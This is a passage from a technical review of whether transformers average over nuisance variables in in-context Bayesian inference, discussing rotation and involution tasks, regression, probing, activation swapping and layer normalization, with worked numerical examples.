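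The examples can fit only one of the n rotations, so their probability under that class is 1/n. They fit (n − k)! of the n! permutations after k examples. If the prior probability of a rotation is π, the posterior for examples that fit a rotation is

P(rotation | examples) = (π/n) / [π/n + (1 − π)(n − k)!/n!]

For 16 symbols and equal priors, the formula gives these values.

| Examples seen | Permutations that still fit | Probability of a rotation | Probability of the output that the rotation predicts |
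|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |

The last column is slightly higher than the one before it because some of the remaining permutations predict the same output as the rotation. The network only has to predict the next output, not the class, so Dalal and colleagues infer the class probability from its prediction. After two examples, 14 outputs are unused, so a probability of 0.942 for the rotation's output implies a class probability of (0.942 − 1/14)/(1 − 1/14) = 0.938.

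The 2.8-million-parameter transformer, whose entropy error was 0.12 bits, had an average error of 0.04 in the class probability when the symbols were the integers 0 to 15. For the first 80,000 training steps, it only ruled out outputs that had already been used, then suddenly began to recognize rotations. When a later example contradicted the rotation, the transformer's predictive entropy rose immediately, as it should.

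The results varied considerably between training runs. A larger network with 25 million parameters reached an error of 0.008 bits in one experiment, but in a longer run a network of the same size still had an error of 0.097 bits after 436,000 steps.

Another class of rules consists of involutions, which swap symbols in pairs, so a rule that maps 3 to 9 must also map 9 to 3. There are 2,027,025 involutions on 16 symbols that map no symbol to itself. Two examples with unrelated symbols hardly distinguish an involution from an arbitrary permutation, so the probability of an involution is still only 0.55. One example that reverses an earlier pair raises it to 0.95. On this task the network's entropy error was only 0.011 bits, and the network learned steadily from the start.

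A 3-cycle rule sends symbols around in groups of three, so no rule is both an involution and a 3-cycle. In this comparison, the network therefore cannot succeed just by preferring the smaller class until something contradicts it. The class probabilities were accurate to about 0.001, though the entropy error was higher, at 0.077 bits. However, the comparison tests averaging over classes only briefly, because the first reversed pair, or its absence, settles the class. After that, the network only has to average within one class.

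### When the symbols change meaning

Dalal and colleagues repeated these experiments with the symbols relabelled at random in every sequence. For rotations, a header gave the order of the symbols on the circle, so the network had the information it needed. The table compares the entropy errors for these tasks and for a similar task that uses multiplication instead of rotation.

| Task | Integer symbols (bits) | Symbols relabelled in each sequence (bits) |
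|---|---|---|
| Rotation or any permutation | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication or any permutation | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involution or any permutation | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involution or 3-cycle | 0.077 | 0.076 |

The networks failed on relabelled rotations at every size, and the error was still 1.17 bits with 316 million parameters. Training the 25-million-parameter network longer, to 500,000 steps, didn't help either.

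The small network seems to have given no probability to outputs already used and equal probability to all the others, as if rotations did not exist. Averaged over the task's sequences, half of which come from rotations, a rule that does this has an entropy error of 1.27 bits, almost exactly the network's. The larger networks may have gained a little by recognizing a shift of zero, which maps every symbol to itself whatever the labels are. That alone would reduce the error to about 1.20 bits.

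The header ablation fits this explanation. When Dalal and colleagues gave the 25-million-parameter network a header with the wrong order, or no header, its error in that evaluation was 1.55 bits, the same as with the correct header. The network had evidently not learned to use the header.

A network that only had to use the header to translate relabelled symbols into integers learned to do so perfectly within 1,500 steps, so reading the header was not the hard part. When the task was to add a shift to a relabelled symbol and give the answer as a relabelled symbol, accuracy reached only 18.6% after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

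In the control with fixed labels, the error fell to 0.009 bits, so the network can handle unfamiliar names for the numbers if the names never change. The error with integers was thirteen times larger, at 0.12 bits. This is puzzling because a transformer begins with an arbitrary vector for each token, so the integers are just another set of fixed labels. The difference presumably comes from the training runs, which is a reason not to read much into modest differences elsewhere in these results.

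Relabelling is therefore a poor test of whether transformers can marginalize. To weigh rotations against permutations, a network must first determine whether the examples fit a rotation. If it couldn't compute that likelihood, it would give the wrong answer even if it averaged perfectly. With involutions, where the likelihood depends only on whether a pair is reversed, the network averaged over the classes accurately despite the relabelling.

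The failure shows how easily one could mistake an incomplete sum for a correct one. The network on relabelled rotations left out one of the two classes of rule, but it still spread its probability sensibly over the unused outputs, and its uncertainty still fell as examples arrived. One can detect the omission only by comparing the network's answer with the exact one.

The likelihood can also be too hard to compute when the labels are fixed. Dalal and colleagues tried rules of the form y = ax + b modulo 17. Identifying such a rule takes two examples and a division. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits with 25 million. They describe this as a limit on what training finds, because they did not try the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations and did not prove that the network cannot represent the solution.

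Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five older general-purpose language models. GPT-4o had an entropy error of 0.60 bits and a class error of 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error of the five, 0.55 bits, but the largest class error, 0.50, so ranking the models by entropy error is again misleading. The measurements are rough because the researchers had only the five most probable tokens for some models and 20 samples per question for others. The models had also never been trained on the task, so comparing them with the small transformer does not isolate their ability to average.

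### Two clusters with a hidden shift

In the two-cluster task of Chaudhry and Gadkari, the nuisance variable is continuous. Both the shift and the direction from one cluster to the other are unknown. A two-layer transformer receives 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions and must decide which cluster a new point came from. The correct answer averages over the possible shifts and directions.

The network is 78.3% accurate and the oracle 84.6%, mostly because the network has less information. If the cluster centres lie one standard deviation from the midpoint between them, an observer who knows the centres is right about 84% of the time. The direction from the midpoint to a centre is one unit long, and an estimate of it from 32 points has an expected squared error of 16/32 = 0.5. This error and the uncertainty about the midpoint reduce the usable separation from 1 to about 0.80 standard deviations,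 which corresponds to an accuracy of 79%, within a percentage point of the network's.

Still, a network can come close to the accuracy limit without marginalizing. When the examples divide evenly between the clusters, the marginalized answer and one that uses only the best estimates of the shift and direction always choose the same cluster, but with different confidence, as they did for the three cues. A test of marginalization would have to compare the network's probabilities with the exact ones, but Chaudhry and Gadkari compared its outputs with the oracle's.

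The network did fall clearly short when the shifts were three times as large as in training. Its accuracy dropped to 64.7%. The training prior can't explain this drop, because 32 points locate the midpoint much more precisely than the prior does. Exact marginalization under that prior would still have given about 79% accuracy.

In a companion task, the clusters had the same centre but different variances. The network was right 83.0% of the time and the oracle 84.0%. The network came closer to the oracle here, but there was less uncertainty to average over, because about 16 points from each cluster, with 16 coordinates each, determine its variance to within roughly 9%.

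Chaudhry and Gadkari also ran ablations on the task with the shift. Removing all positional information made no difference, which makes sense because the order of the examples carries no information. When they froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing. They infer that the network must learn which points to compare.

But another variant weakens that inference. Accuracy also fell to chance when each point and its label were presented as two separate tokens instead of one. This change removes no information, so the network must have failed to learn in that format. The version with frozen attention may have failed for a similar reason, in which case its result would be evidence about training, not about what the trained network computes.

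### Predicting a whole distribution

Regression with unknown weights is a more direct test, because uncertainty about the weights should widen the prediction. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the network sees six examples of a linear relation with three unknown weights and known noise. Its predictions had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact ones, compared with 0.22 nats for an MLP of the same size.

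The result looks less decisive when compared with the best-guess answer, which fixes the weights at their most probable values. With a noise variance of 0.25 and evenly spread inputs, six examples leave each weight with a variance of 1/(1 + 6/0.25) = 0.04. For a typical new input, this adds 0.12 to the correct predictive variance, bringing it to 0.37. The best-guess answer would use 0.25 and diverge from the exact prediction by about 0.044 nats. Unevenly spread inputs would increase this gap. The network's average error is smaller than the gap, but not by enough to show which answer the network approximates.

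Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, studied a richer regression task in which the unknown is a whole function, drawn from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). If the smoothness and noise are known, the exact prediction is a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from solving a system of linear equations. They prove that a stack of attention layers can solve this system by repeatedly correcting an estimate. Each layer compares the current estimate with the examples, weights the errors by how similar each example is to the new input, and adjusts the estimate. A final feed-forward stage converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of bins.

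Kang and colleagues also found that dividing by the sum of the attention weights is useful. Without the division, twice as many examples produce a correction about twice as large, so a step size that suits 100 examples can overshoot with 200. Dividing by the sum turns the total into an average. They trained both versions on 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the version without division had sharply higher errors, while the version with division stayed accurate. This is direct evidence that division helps with probabilistic prediction, but it helps by keeping an iterative calculation stable, not by weighing the values of a nuisance variable.

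One of their additional experiments does include nuisance variables. The smoothness and noise level each take one of three values and are not given to the network, so the exact prediction is a weighted average of nine Gaussians. Intervals that should contain the true value 50% of the time did so 56% to 60% of the time, and those that should contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% to 94.2% of the time.

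Exact marginalization would give 50% and 95% on average. If the network used too similar a width for different datasets, coverage would be too high for the 50% interval and too low for the 95% interval. Its intervals would be too wide when the function is smooth and the noise is low, and too narrow in harder cases. If the network kept the output stage of the main experiments, it could also produce only a single Gaussian, not an average of several. So the transformer predicts well when the smoothness and noise are known, and less accurately when it has to average over them.

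*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer to sample from the joint posterior of all the hidden variables in a statistical model. They used several common models, including mixtures of Gaussians and factor analysis. They report that the samples are very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard but slower sampling method.

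Such a network does not need to marginalize, because anyone with joint samples of s and n can get the posterior of s by ignoring the values of n. Its training data also include the true values of every hidden variable, whereas the networks above never saw the nuisance variable as a label and had to infer what they needed about it. Reuter and colleagues' work is therefore good evidence that transformers can represent complicated posteriors, but it does not show that they sum over nuisance variables internally.

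### What matching outputs leave undecided

As with the three cues, different calculations could produce the same probabilities. On the hidden Markov task, the forward algorithm updates the five state probabilities after every symbol, but a network could instead combine only the last ten or so symbols in a single calculation. With transition probabilities drawn as Agarwal and colleagues draw them, the influence of a past state typically shrinks by a factor of nearly three at each step. After ten steps, only about 0.00005 of that influence remains, so ignoring older symbols would hardly change the output.

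For rotations, the formula depends only on the number of examples and whether they fit a rotation. A network could therefore look up the few resulting probabilities instead of averaging over the 87 billion permutations that remain possible after two examples.

Accurate outputs also leave open which layers do the averaging, and whether the network represents a posterior for the nuisance variable at all.

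## Which invariances should appear inside the model, and where?

If a network averages over a nuisance variable n, its internal state should at some point depend on n only through the answer. More exactly, once no later output depends on n, the state that produces the answer need depend on the input x only through p(s | x), the posterior over the target s. Two inputs with the same posterior can then lead to the same state, even if their evidence about n differs greatly.

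This prediction follows from what the task requires, so it shows what information a network can lose without performing worse, but not what training will remove. The closest measurements come from hidden Markov tasks. The figures for the cue task below are calculations, and the tests on it are proposals.

Matched inputs are the natural way to check the prediction because they give the same posterior over the target but different posteriors over the nuisance variable. For example, if the reliability is either 0.9 or 0.6, any sequence with equal numbers of + and − cues leaves the probability of each sign at 0.5, but the disagreement between the cues is evidence for the lower reliability.

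| Cues so far | Probability of a positive sign | Probability that the reliability is 0.9 | Probability of a positive sign after one further + |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| +− | 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.682 |
| ++−− | 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.637 |

The cues +− have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the higher reliability and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the lower one, so the posterior probability of the higher reliability is 0.09/0.33 = 0.273. The next + is then correct with probability 0.273 × 0.9 + 0.727 × 0.6 = 0.682.

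The correct answer in all three of these states is 0.5. If a network merged them for that reason, it would have to give the same answer for all three after the next +, and that answer would be wrong in at least two cases. The network therefore has to keep information about the reliability until the last cue.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) calls a function of the history a belief state if it predicts the future as well as the whole history does. In the cue task, the joint posterior p(s, n | x) is a belief state while more cues may come, but p(s | x) is not. Once only the answer remains to be predicted, p(s | x) is enough.

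### Where a transformer can lose the nuisance

A recurrent network has one running state, so that state must carry the evidence about reliability from cue to cue. A transformer can attend directly to earlier cues. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that it therefore has no inherent pressure to compress the history into one summary. Perhaps no position encodes a posterior over the reliability until the network computes one from the cues at the end.

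The architecture limits where the information can disappear. No position attends to later ones, so the state at a cue can't depend on whether another cue will follow. That state affects later positions only through each attention layer's keys and values, which are computed from the residual stream entering that layer. What the last block adds at a position can therefore affect only the answer at that position.

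If the network answers after every cue and stores its evidence as a running belief, it can safely drop the reliability only in the last block. If it answers once, at a question mark after the last cue, it can drop the reliability at that position as soon as it has computed the sum. In either case, the states at the cues may keep the reliability information.

The most relevant measurements are in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers on sequences from small hidden Markov models and used linear regression to look for the exact posterior over hidden states in the residual stream. One of the processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Like the reliability after +−, the first bit doesn't affect the next prediction, because the second bit is 1 with probability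 0.5 either way, but it is needed to predict the third bit.

This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues found that the final layer represented these beliefs poorly, while a regression on all the layers together recovered them well. In a second process, called Mess3, differences between beliefs affect the next-token predictions, and the final layer represented the beliefs accurately. Both results fit the prediction that distinctions between beliefs fade by the final layer unless they affect the output.

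They also measured how well two sets of true distances explain the distances between pairs of recovered beliefs. In the process with the random bits, distances between the exact beliefs explained 95% of the variance, and distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The 95% is partly a result of fitting the regression to the exact beliefs. The 31% is more informative, because it means that the network keeps much more than its current prediction.

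The evidence that the final layer loses information is weaker than it may seem. No single layer represented the 36 beliefs well, and a regression on all layers has several times as many inputs as a regression on one, which alone improves the fit. Shai, Marzen and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. As with Mamba's last layer, a poor linear fit doesn't mean the information is missing.

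### Why a trained network may keep it anyway

The loss depends only on the output, which in the cue task depends only on the difference between the scores for + and −. Only one direction of the final normalized stream sets that difference. In a stream 64 numbers wide, the state could vary with the reliability in many other directions without changing the loss.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give the distinction we need. Let I(a; b) be the mutual information between a and b. A representation z is sufficient if it contains as much information about the target as the input does, so that I(z; s) = I(x; s). It is minimal if, among sufficient representations, it contains the least information about the input. They measure dependence on a nuisance variable by I(z; n) and call z invariant when this is zero. For a sufficient z,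 and a nuisance variable that is independent of the target and reaches z only through x, they prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; s)

The right-hand side is the information z retains about the input beyond what it needs to predict the target. If the input determines the target, a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

Achille and Soatto say that the remaining uncertainty about the target is usually small enough to ignore. Known-posterior tasks are an exception because they are designed to leave the target uncertain. After three cues, the entropy of the sign averages 0.62 bits, down from 1 bit initially.

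Even the ideal answer is then not invariant in their strict sense. The ideal answer is 0.936 or 0.064 when all three cues agree, which happens 73% of the time when the reliability is 0.9 but only 28% of the time when it is 0.6. Either answer is therefore evidence of high reliability. The answer contains about 0.15 bits of information about n, and no sufficient representation can contain less, because p(s | x) can be calculated from any such representation. An experimenter should therefore look for a state that contains no information about n beyond what is in p(s | x), rather than for I(z; n) = 0.

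Three cues are too few for that test if the two reliabilities never change. Each number of + cues gives a different answer, so two different inputs have the same answer only if they contain the same cues in a different order. Reordering the cues doesn't change what can be inferred about the reliability either.

Cross-entropy training rewards a representation for keeping the information that predicts the target (sufficiency), but not for discarding the rest (minimality). Achille and Soatto show that a bottleneck between layers, or noise such as dropout, can push a network towards minimality. They also show that stacked layers become progressively less sensitive to nuisances if each layer depends only on the one before. They note that skip connections can break this chain between layers, though whole blocks still form a chain. A transformer's residual stream consists of such connections, so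 whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

Small transformers seem to keep nuisance information that their outputs don't need. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) trained a three-layer transformer on numbers from a Gaussian whose mean and precision varied between sequences. By their account, predicting the mean was the best way to minimize the training loss. Under their prior, the best prediction after k numbers is (1 + their sum)/(1 + k), which doesn't involve the precision. Yet a linear probe could read the precision from the network's state at the last number. They take this as evidence that the network infers the sufficient statistics of the data. A network can therefore make good predictions without its internal state becoming invariant to a nuisance variable.

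The same network did lose other information. A probe on the state at the tenth number recovered that number perfectly but the previous nine only roughly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network summarizes the sequence instead of memorizing it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks without attention to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so it was useless for the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, although these did the task equally well. A narrow transformer may therefore come closer to the predicted invariance than a wide one that gives equally good answers.

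### A linear probe can do the summing

If a linear probe recovers the correct marginal from a layer, that doesn't show that the network has already averaged over the reliability there. Suppose that after +++ the layer holds the four joint probabilities, 0.722, 0.214, 0.001 and 0.063, along four separate directions. The marginal probability of a positive sign is the sum of the first two, 0.936. A linear probe with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0 returns this value by computing the sum itself.

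This problem is general because marginalization is a linear operation on joint probabilities. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) writes it as multiplication by a vector of ones for each variable summed out. A linear probe can therefore find p(s | x) in a layer even if the model has not yet summed out any variable there.

Logarithms behave differently. For fixed candidate reliabilities, k plus cues and m minus cues, the log joint probability of the cues, a positive sign and a reliability n is

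k log n + m log(1 − n) + log ¼

Each log joint probability is linear in k and m, so any linear probe on these terms gives a weighted sum of k and m plus a constant. Exchanging + and − must reverse the sign of the log odds, so the probe's output must be a multiple of k − m. Normalizing the joint probabilities doesn't help, because it subtracts the same term for both signs. The probe must therefore give + and ++− the same answer, although the correct answers are 0.75 and 0.682. If a linear probe separates them correctly, the layer can't contain only the log joint probabilities.

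Nobody knows in advance which form a network uses, so it helps to train a probe for the joint posterior as well as one for the marginal. If both succeed at the same layer, the marginal probe may be doing the sum over the nuisance variable itself. If only the marginal is readable, the network has more likely done the sum already, though the joint may also be present in a form that the probe can't read.

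Comparing a probe's accuracy on two targets can mislead when one target depends on tokens the transformer has not read. Zhang and colleagues probed a transformer's internal state after each token on a hidden Markov task with four states. Their probe identified the most probable next hidden state, according to the exact posterior, with 90.8% accuracy, but the state on the single most probable path with only 59.8% accuracy. This gap is weak evidence that the network sums over paths instead of committing to the best one, because they computed the best path from the whole sequence, including later tokens that the transformer had not read. The gap was much smaller, 86.5% against 80.8%, when the transformer had also read the token emitted by the hidden state in question.

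A probe can also learn a task during its own training, so its accuracy may not reflect what the model represents. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes control tasks in which probes often performed well on arbitrary labels. In the cue task, a suitable control would train the same kind of probe on a random label assigned to each combination of header and cue counts.

### Do transformers store joint or separate beliefs?

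A network that kept separate beliefs about the sign and the reliability would need less room than one that kept a joint belief, but in the cue task it would lose the correlation between them. After +++, the probability of a positive sign is 0.936 and the probability that the reliability is 0.9 is 0.723. The two are correlated because a negative sign is plausible only if the cues are poor. If the next cue is −, the correct probability of a positive sign is 0.802, whereas a network that treated the two beliefs as independent would answer 0.765.

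Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which layout transformers learn. They ran five hidden processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional belief. At each step, three of the processes emitted one of three symbols and the other two emitted one of four. They encoded each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations as a single token, with nothing in the tokens to indicate that there were five processes.

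A joint belief over five three-state variables has 3⁵ = 243 components, which ordinarily sum to one, leaving 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. In a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, accounting for 95% of the variance in activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The joint layout would have needed 135. The result was similar with a 480-dimensional stream, which had ample room for the joint belief.

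To test whether the beliefs had separate directions, the experimenters varied one process at a time and kept the others fixed. The dimensions needed for each of the five processes added up to 14, while all the activations together needed 12, so the overlap was small. They point out that this check was necessary because a good linear fit to each belief does not show that the beliefs occupy separate subspaces.

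Since these processes were independent, the network could update each belief separately and never had to sum over four processes to find the belief about the fifth. The separate subspaces are therefore not evidence of marginalization. Each belief also corresponded to a different prediction for the next symbol of its process, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network loses beliefs that its output no longer needs.

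A second experiment is closer to the cue task. With probability ε, a random token replaced the true one, and the network was not told when this happened. Whether a token is genuine is a nuisance variable shared by all five processes. If a token's symbol for one process is surprising, the whole token is more likely to be noise, so the network should also give less weight to its evidence about the other four. This makes the exact beliefs about the five processes correlated, so keeping a separate belief for each one loses information.

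At every noise level, the activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly spread into further dimensions as the loss fell. At ε = 0.2, the trained network was still near the separate layout. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues infer that transformers are biased toward keeping beliefs separate, even when this reduces accuracy somewhat.

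However, variance is a poor measure of how much information a direction carries. The remaining 5% could contain the correlations between the beliefs, and the loss might depend heavily on them. In the cue task, one could instead look for the preference in the output, by checking whether the model makes the errors early in training that independent beliefs would produce, such as answering 0.765 for +++−.

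### Matched inputs that can tell the rules apart

The balanced sequences in the first table show why the network must keep the reliability. However, they are poor test inputs for the final state, because all the rules give 0.5 on them and they differ in length.

The header that lists two candidate reliabilities solves both problems because it can change the evidence about reliability without changing the cues. The pairs (0.9, 0.6) and (0.72, 0.70) give almost the same answer for +++.

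| Cues | Candidate reliabilities | Marginalized | Plug-in | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| +++ | 0.72 and 0.70 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Seven +, three − | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.835 |
| Seven +, three − | 0.72 and 0.70 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.967 |

The first two rows share only the marginalized answer. The expected reliability is 0.82 with the first header and 0.71 with the second, and if a − follows, the correct answers differ too, at 0.802 and 0.857. The inputs are matched only for a network that reports the sign. For a network that predicts the next cue after +++, the correct probability of another + is 0.803 with the first header and 0.684 with the second.

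The simplest test measures how far the normalized residual stream at the answer position moves at each layer when the header changes. It compares this distance for +++, where the correct log odds change by only 0.006, with the distance for seven + and three −, where they change by 1.7. If the network discards the reliability once it has computed the answer, the first distance should become small relative to the second in the last layers, though the two may be similar in earlier layers. An experimenter should average over many such pairs, since any one pair may be unusual.

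Large distances at the end would not show that the network fails to marginalize, because the states may differ only in directions that don't affect the output. A probe that gives the same output for both headers would not show that the network has marginalized either, because the probe may be doing the sum itself. If a layer held the joint probabilities, they would be 0.722, 0.214, 0.001 and 0.063 with the first header and about 0.488, 0.448, 0.029 and 0.035 with the second. A probe that adds the first two numbers would return 0.936 both times, although the states are far apart.

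### Training a probe at one nuisance value and testing it at another

Neuroscientists use a stricter probe test, which *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* calls cross-condition generalization. Ordinarily, a researcher trains a probe on some trials from every experimental condition and tests it on the remaining trials. In the stricter test, the researcher trains the probe on some conditions and tests it on the others. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* applies this test to objects with two colours, two shapes and two widths. A probe might learn to read one feature using objects with some combinations of the other two features, then be tested on objects with the remaining combinations.

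Success means that the code for one variable keeps roughly the same form when the others change. A variable can still be encoded when the test fails. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* used a decoder trained to tell left from right for a person's own position in a game. The decoder scored 0.73 for the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 for the other prey, where chance is 0.5. A score so far below chance indicates that the code for the other prey ran in the opposite direction.

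For the cue task, the conditions would be values of the reliability. The probe should predict the log odds, not just their sign. The majority of the cues gives the best choice at every reliability, so a probe that only classified the sign would generalize perfectly even if the layer only counted the cues.

Suppose the header first reveals the reliability by listing it twice. Each + then adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to the log odds at a reliability of 0.9, but only log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at 0.6. A probe trained at 0.9 on a layer that only counts cues would overstate the log odds at 0.6 by a factor of 5.4. At a layer that has weighted the cues, the factor should be close to 1. Measuring this factor at each layer would show where the network applies the reliability.

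That still doesn't test averaging, because nothing was uncertain. The next step is to train the probe with the header (0.72, 0.70), where the correct log odds are almost exactly 0.9 times k − m, and test it with (0.9, 0.6) on inputs such as + and ++−. At a layer that encodes only k − m, the probe gives both inputs the same log odds. The correct values are 1.10 and 0.76, and the probe should reproduce this difference only at layers where the network has taken the disagreement in ++− into account. The probe must not be retrained on the second header, because it could then learn the correction itself.

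### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Distances and probes show what information is present. To test whether the network uses it, an experimenter can run both matched inputs, copy the residual stream at one position and layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue.

The experimenter can swap the stream at the last + of +++ between the two headers. If the state depends only on the posterior over the sign, the immediate answer should stay at 0.936. The next step is to add a −. If later positions use a running belief about the reliability carried in the swapped state, the answer should move from 0.802 towards 0.857. If it stays at 0.802, the network may be recomputing the reliability from the header and the individual cues, as unrestricted attention allows. The experimenter can then extend the swap to more positions until the answer moves.

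A swap after the last block can't affect any later position, so only swaps at earlier layers can test whether the model uses the reliability when it processes later cues. If a swap at an early layer changes the immediate answer, that isn't evidence of failure, because the network may not have completed the sum by that layer.

The experiment also needs a swap that should change the answer. The cues +++ and −−− give the same belief about reliability but opposite beliefs about the sign. Copying the final stream from one to the other must change the answer from 0.936 to 0.064. If it doesn't, the procedure has a mistake, and finding no effect between matched inputs would not be evidence of invariance.

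Swapping whole states can show where the information is, but identifying the operation that summed over the nuisance variable requires editing attention or normalization directly.

### Invariance without marginalization

A symmetry of the task can make a model's internal state invariant whichever rule the model uses. For example, reordering the cues changes neither the posterior over the sign nor the posterior over the reliability, so the plug-in and best-guess answers also stay the same. Transformations that change the nuisance variable are more interesting, but the usual intuition about them can be wrong.

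*Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) compares two ways to remove a nuisance g, an image transformation such as a shift or change of scale, from the likelihood of a scene. One takes the largest likelihood over all g, and the other averages the likelihood over g. The maximum is always invariant to these transformations, but the average is invariant only if the prior over g is uniform, meaning that applying a further transformation leaves the prior unchanged.

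If some values of the nuisance variable are more probable than others, perfect invariance can be evidence that a network is not marginalizing. An example is a network that ignores a common scale even though that scale has a typical size. Matching inputs by their exact posterior avoids this problem, because the posterior rather than the transformation then determines which states should agree.

A network may also be invariant because it ignores the relevant input. The networks that failed on relabelled rotations, for example, had not learned to use the header. In the cue task, a network that ignored the header would give the same answer in the first two rows of the last table, so it would pass the matched test. It would fail on seven + and three −, where the same change of header should raise the answer from 0.865 to 0.972. Every matched pair therefore needs an unmatched partner, in which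 the same change should alter the answer.

The last problem is that inputs can look matched when their outputs are close to 0 or 1. After ten + cues, the correct answer is 0.9997 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and 0.99996 with 0.8 and 0.7. These look identical on a plot of probabilities, but the log odds are 8.1 and 10.0, so the inputs are not matched. Even if we compare log odds, the network's values may be inaccurate in this range, because errors there barely change the training loss. It's better to choose matched inputs for which the sign is uncertain.

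## What does layer normalization do in a transformer that infers a hidden cause?

Softmax attention averages its inputs, so it can lose information about how many cues there were. Mohammadpour and Franke found that in small transformers that infer a hidden cause, the final layer normalization restores that information in the answer. They traced the calculation from the token embeddings to the output, then changed the internal belief to test whether the predictions changed accordingly. Their results are good evidence that layer normalization can take part in Bayesian inference, but here it combines evidence, which is different from marginalizing.

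### One cause with two effects

The training data come from three contexts. Each has a hidden cause, which is + or − with equal probability, and two effects. Each effect independently matches the cause's sign with probability p, the cue strength, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. To produce a triplet, the program picks a context, draws the three signs, writes them as three tokens in random order and adds a delimiter. Every context has its own six tokens, so each token identifies the context, the variable and its sign.

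Let λ = log(p/(1 − p)). The log odds of a positive cause are λ after one positive effect, 2λ after two, and 0 if the effects disagree. Negative effects reverse the sign, and seeing the cause itself makes the log odds infinite.

| Cue strength p | λ | Probability of a positive cause after one + effect | After two + effects | Probability that the second effect is + after one + effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
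| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.82 |

Only the last column requires marginalization. When the network predicts one effect from the other, the cause is a nuisance variable. For p = 0.8, summing over the cause gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, whereas a best-guess rule would treat the cause as certainly positive and give 0.8.

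Because the order is random, the network must also allow for either the cause or the other effect coming next. After one + effect with p = 0.8, the exact next-token probabilities are 0.40 for a positive cause, 0.10 for a negative cause, 0.34 for a positive second effect, and 0.16 for a negative second effect.

For each network, Mohammadpour and Franke chose one context in which they removed the cause from the loss and hid it from attention whenever it came after both effects. The network therefore never learned to infer the cause from two effects in that context, though it could learn the cue strength from triplets in other orders. They trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each, using 15 random seeds for each of the three choices of context.

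They compared each network with the exact probabilities every ten training steps and kept the best version. Their description does not make clear whether this comparison included the withheld cases. If it did, the selection favoured versions that happened to do well on those cases, which would make the generalization somewhat less impressive.

At the withheld positions, the KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times the overall average but far below that of a random baseline. Once the cause had appeared in the input, changing the sign of one effect barely changed the networks' prediction of the other, consistent with the structure of the data. Changing the sign of the cause moved the prediction by a total variation distance of 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60.

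### From tokens to a three-valued belief

Mohammadpour and Franke first split the six token embeddings of each context into parts that depend on the variable, the sign, and the interaction between the two. The variable accounts for most of the variation. The + and − tokens of an effect lie further apart in contexts with stronger cues, so the network has stored the cue strength in its embeddings during training and doesn't have to infer it from the sequence.

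Only one attention layer in each network contributes to the prediction, the first layer in 31 networks and the second in 14. The researchers tested this by copying a layer's attention output at the last token from one run into another run that ended in a different token. Copying both layers' outputs changed the prediction no more than copying the contributing layer's output alone. The skip connection, which carries the token's own information around attention, also contributes. Copying it alone reproduced 47% of the difference between the runs, and copying it together with the contributing layer's output reproduced all of it.

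The useful layer's attention weights depend on position, not content. The researchers fitted the residual stream after this layer as a constant plus one vector for each of the two tokens seen. The fit left almost no variance unexplained, whereas the same fit to random numbers would leave 57%. Each token's vector was 0.54 to 0.57 times as large as when the token appeared alone. This factor would be 1 if the layer added the tokens and 0.5 if it averaged them, so the layer nearly averages them.

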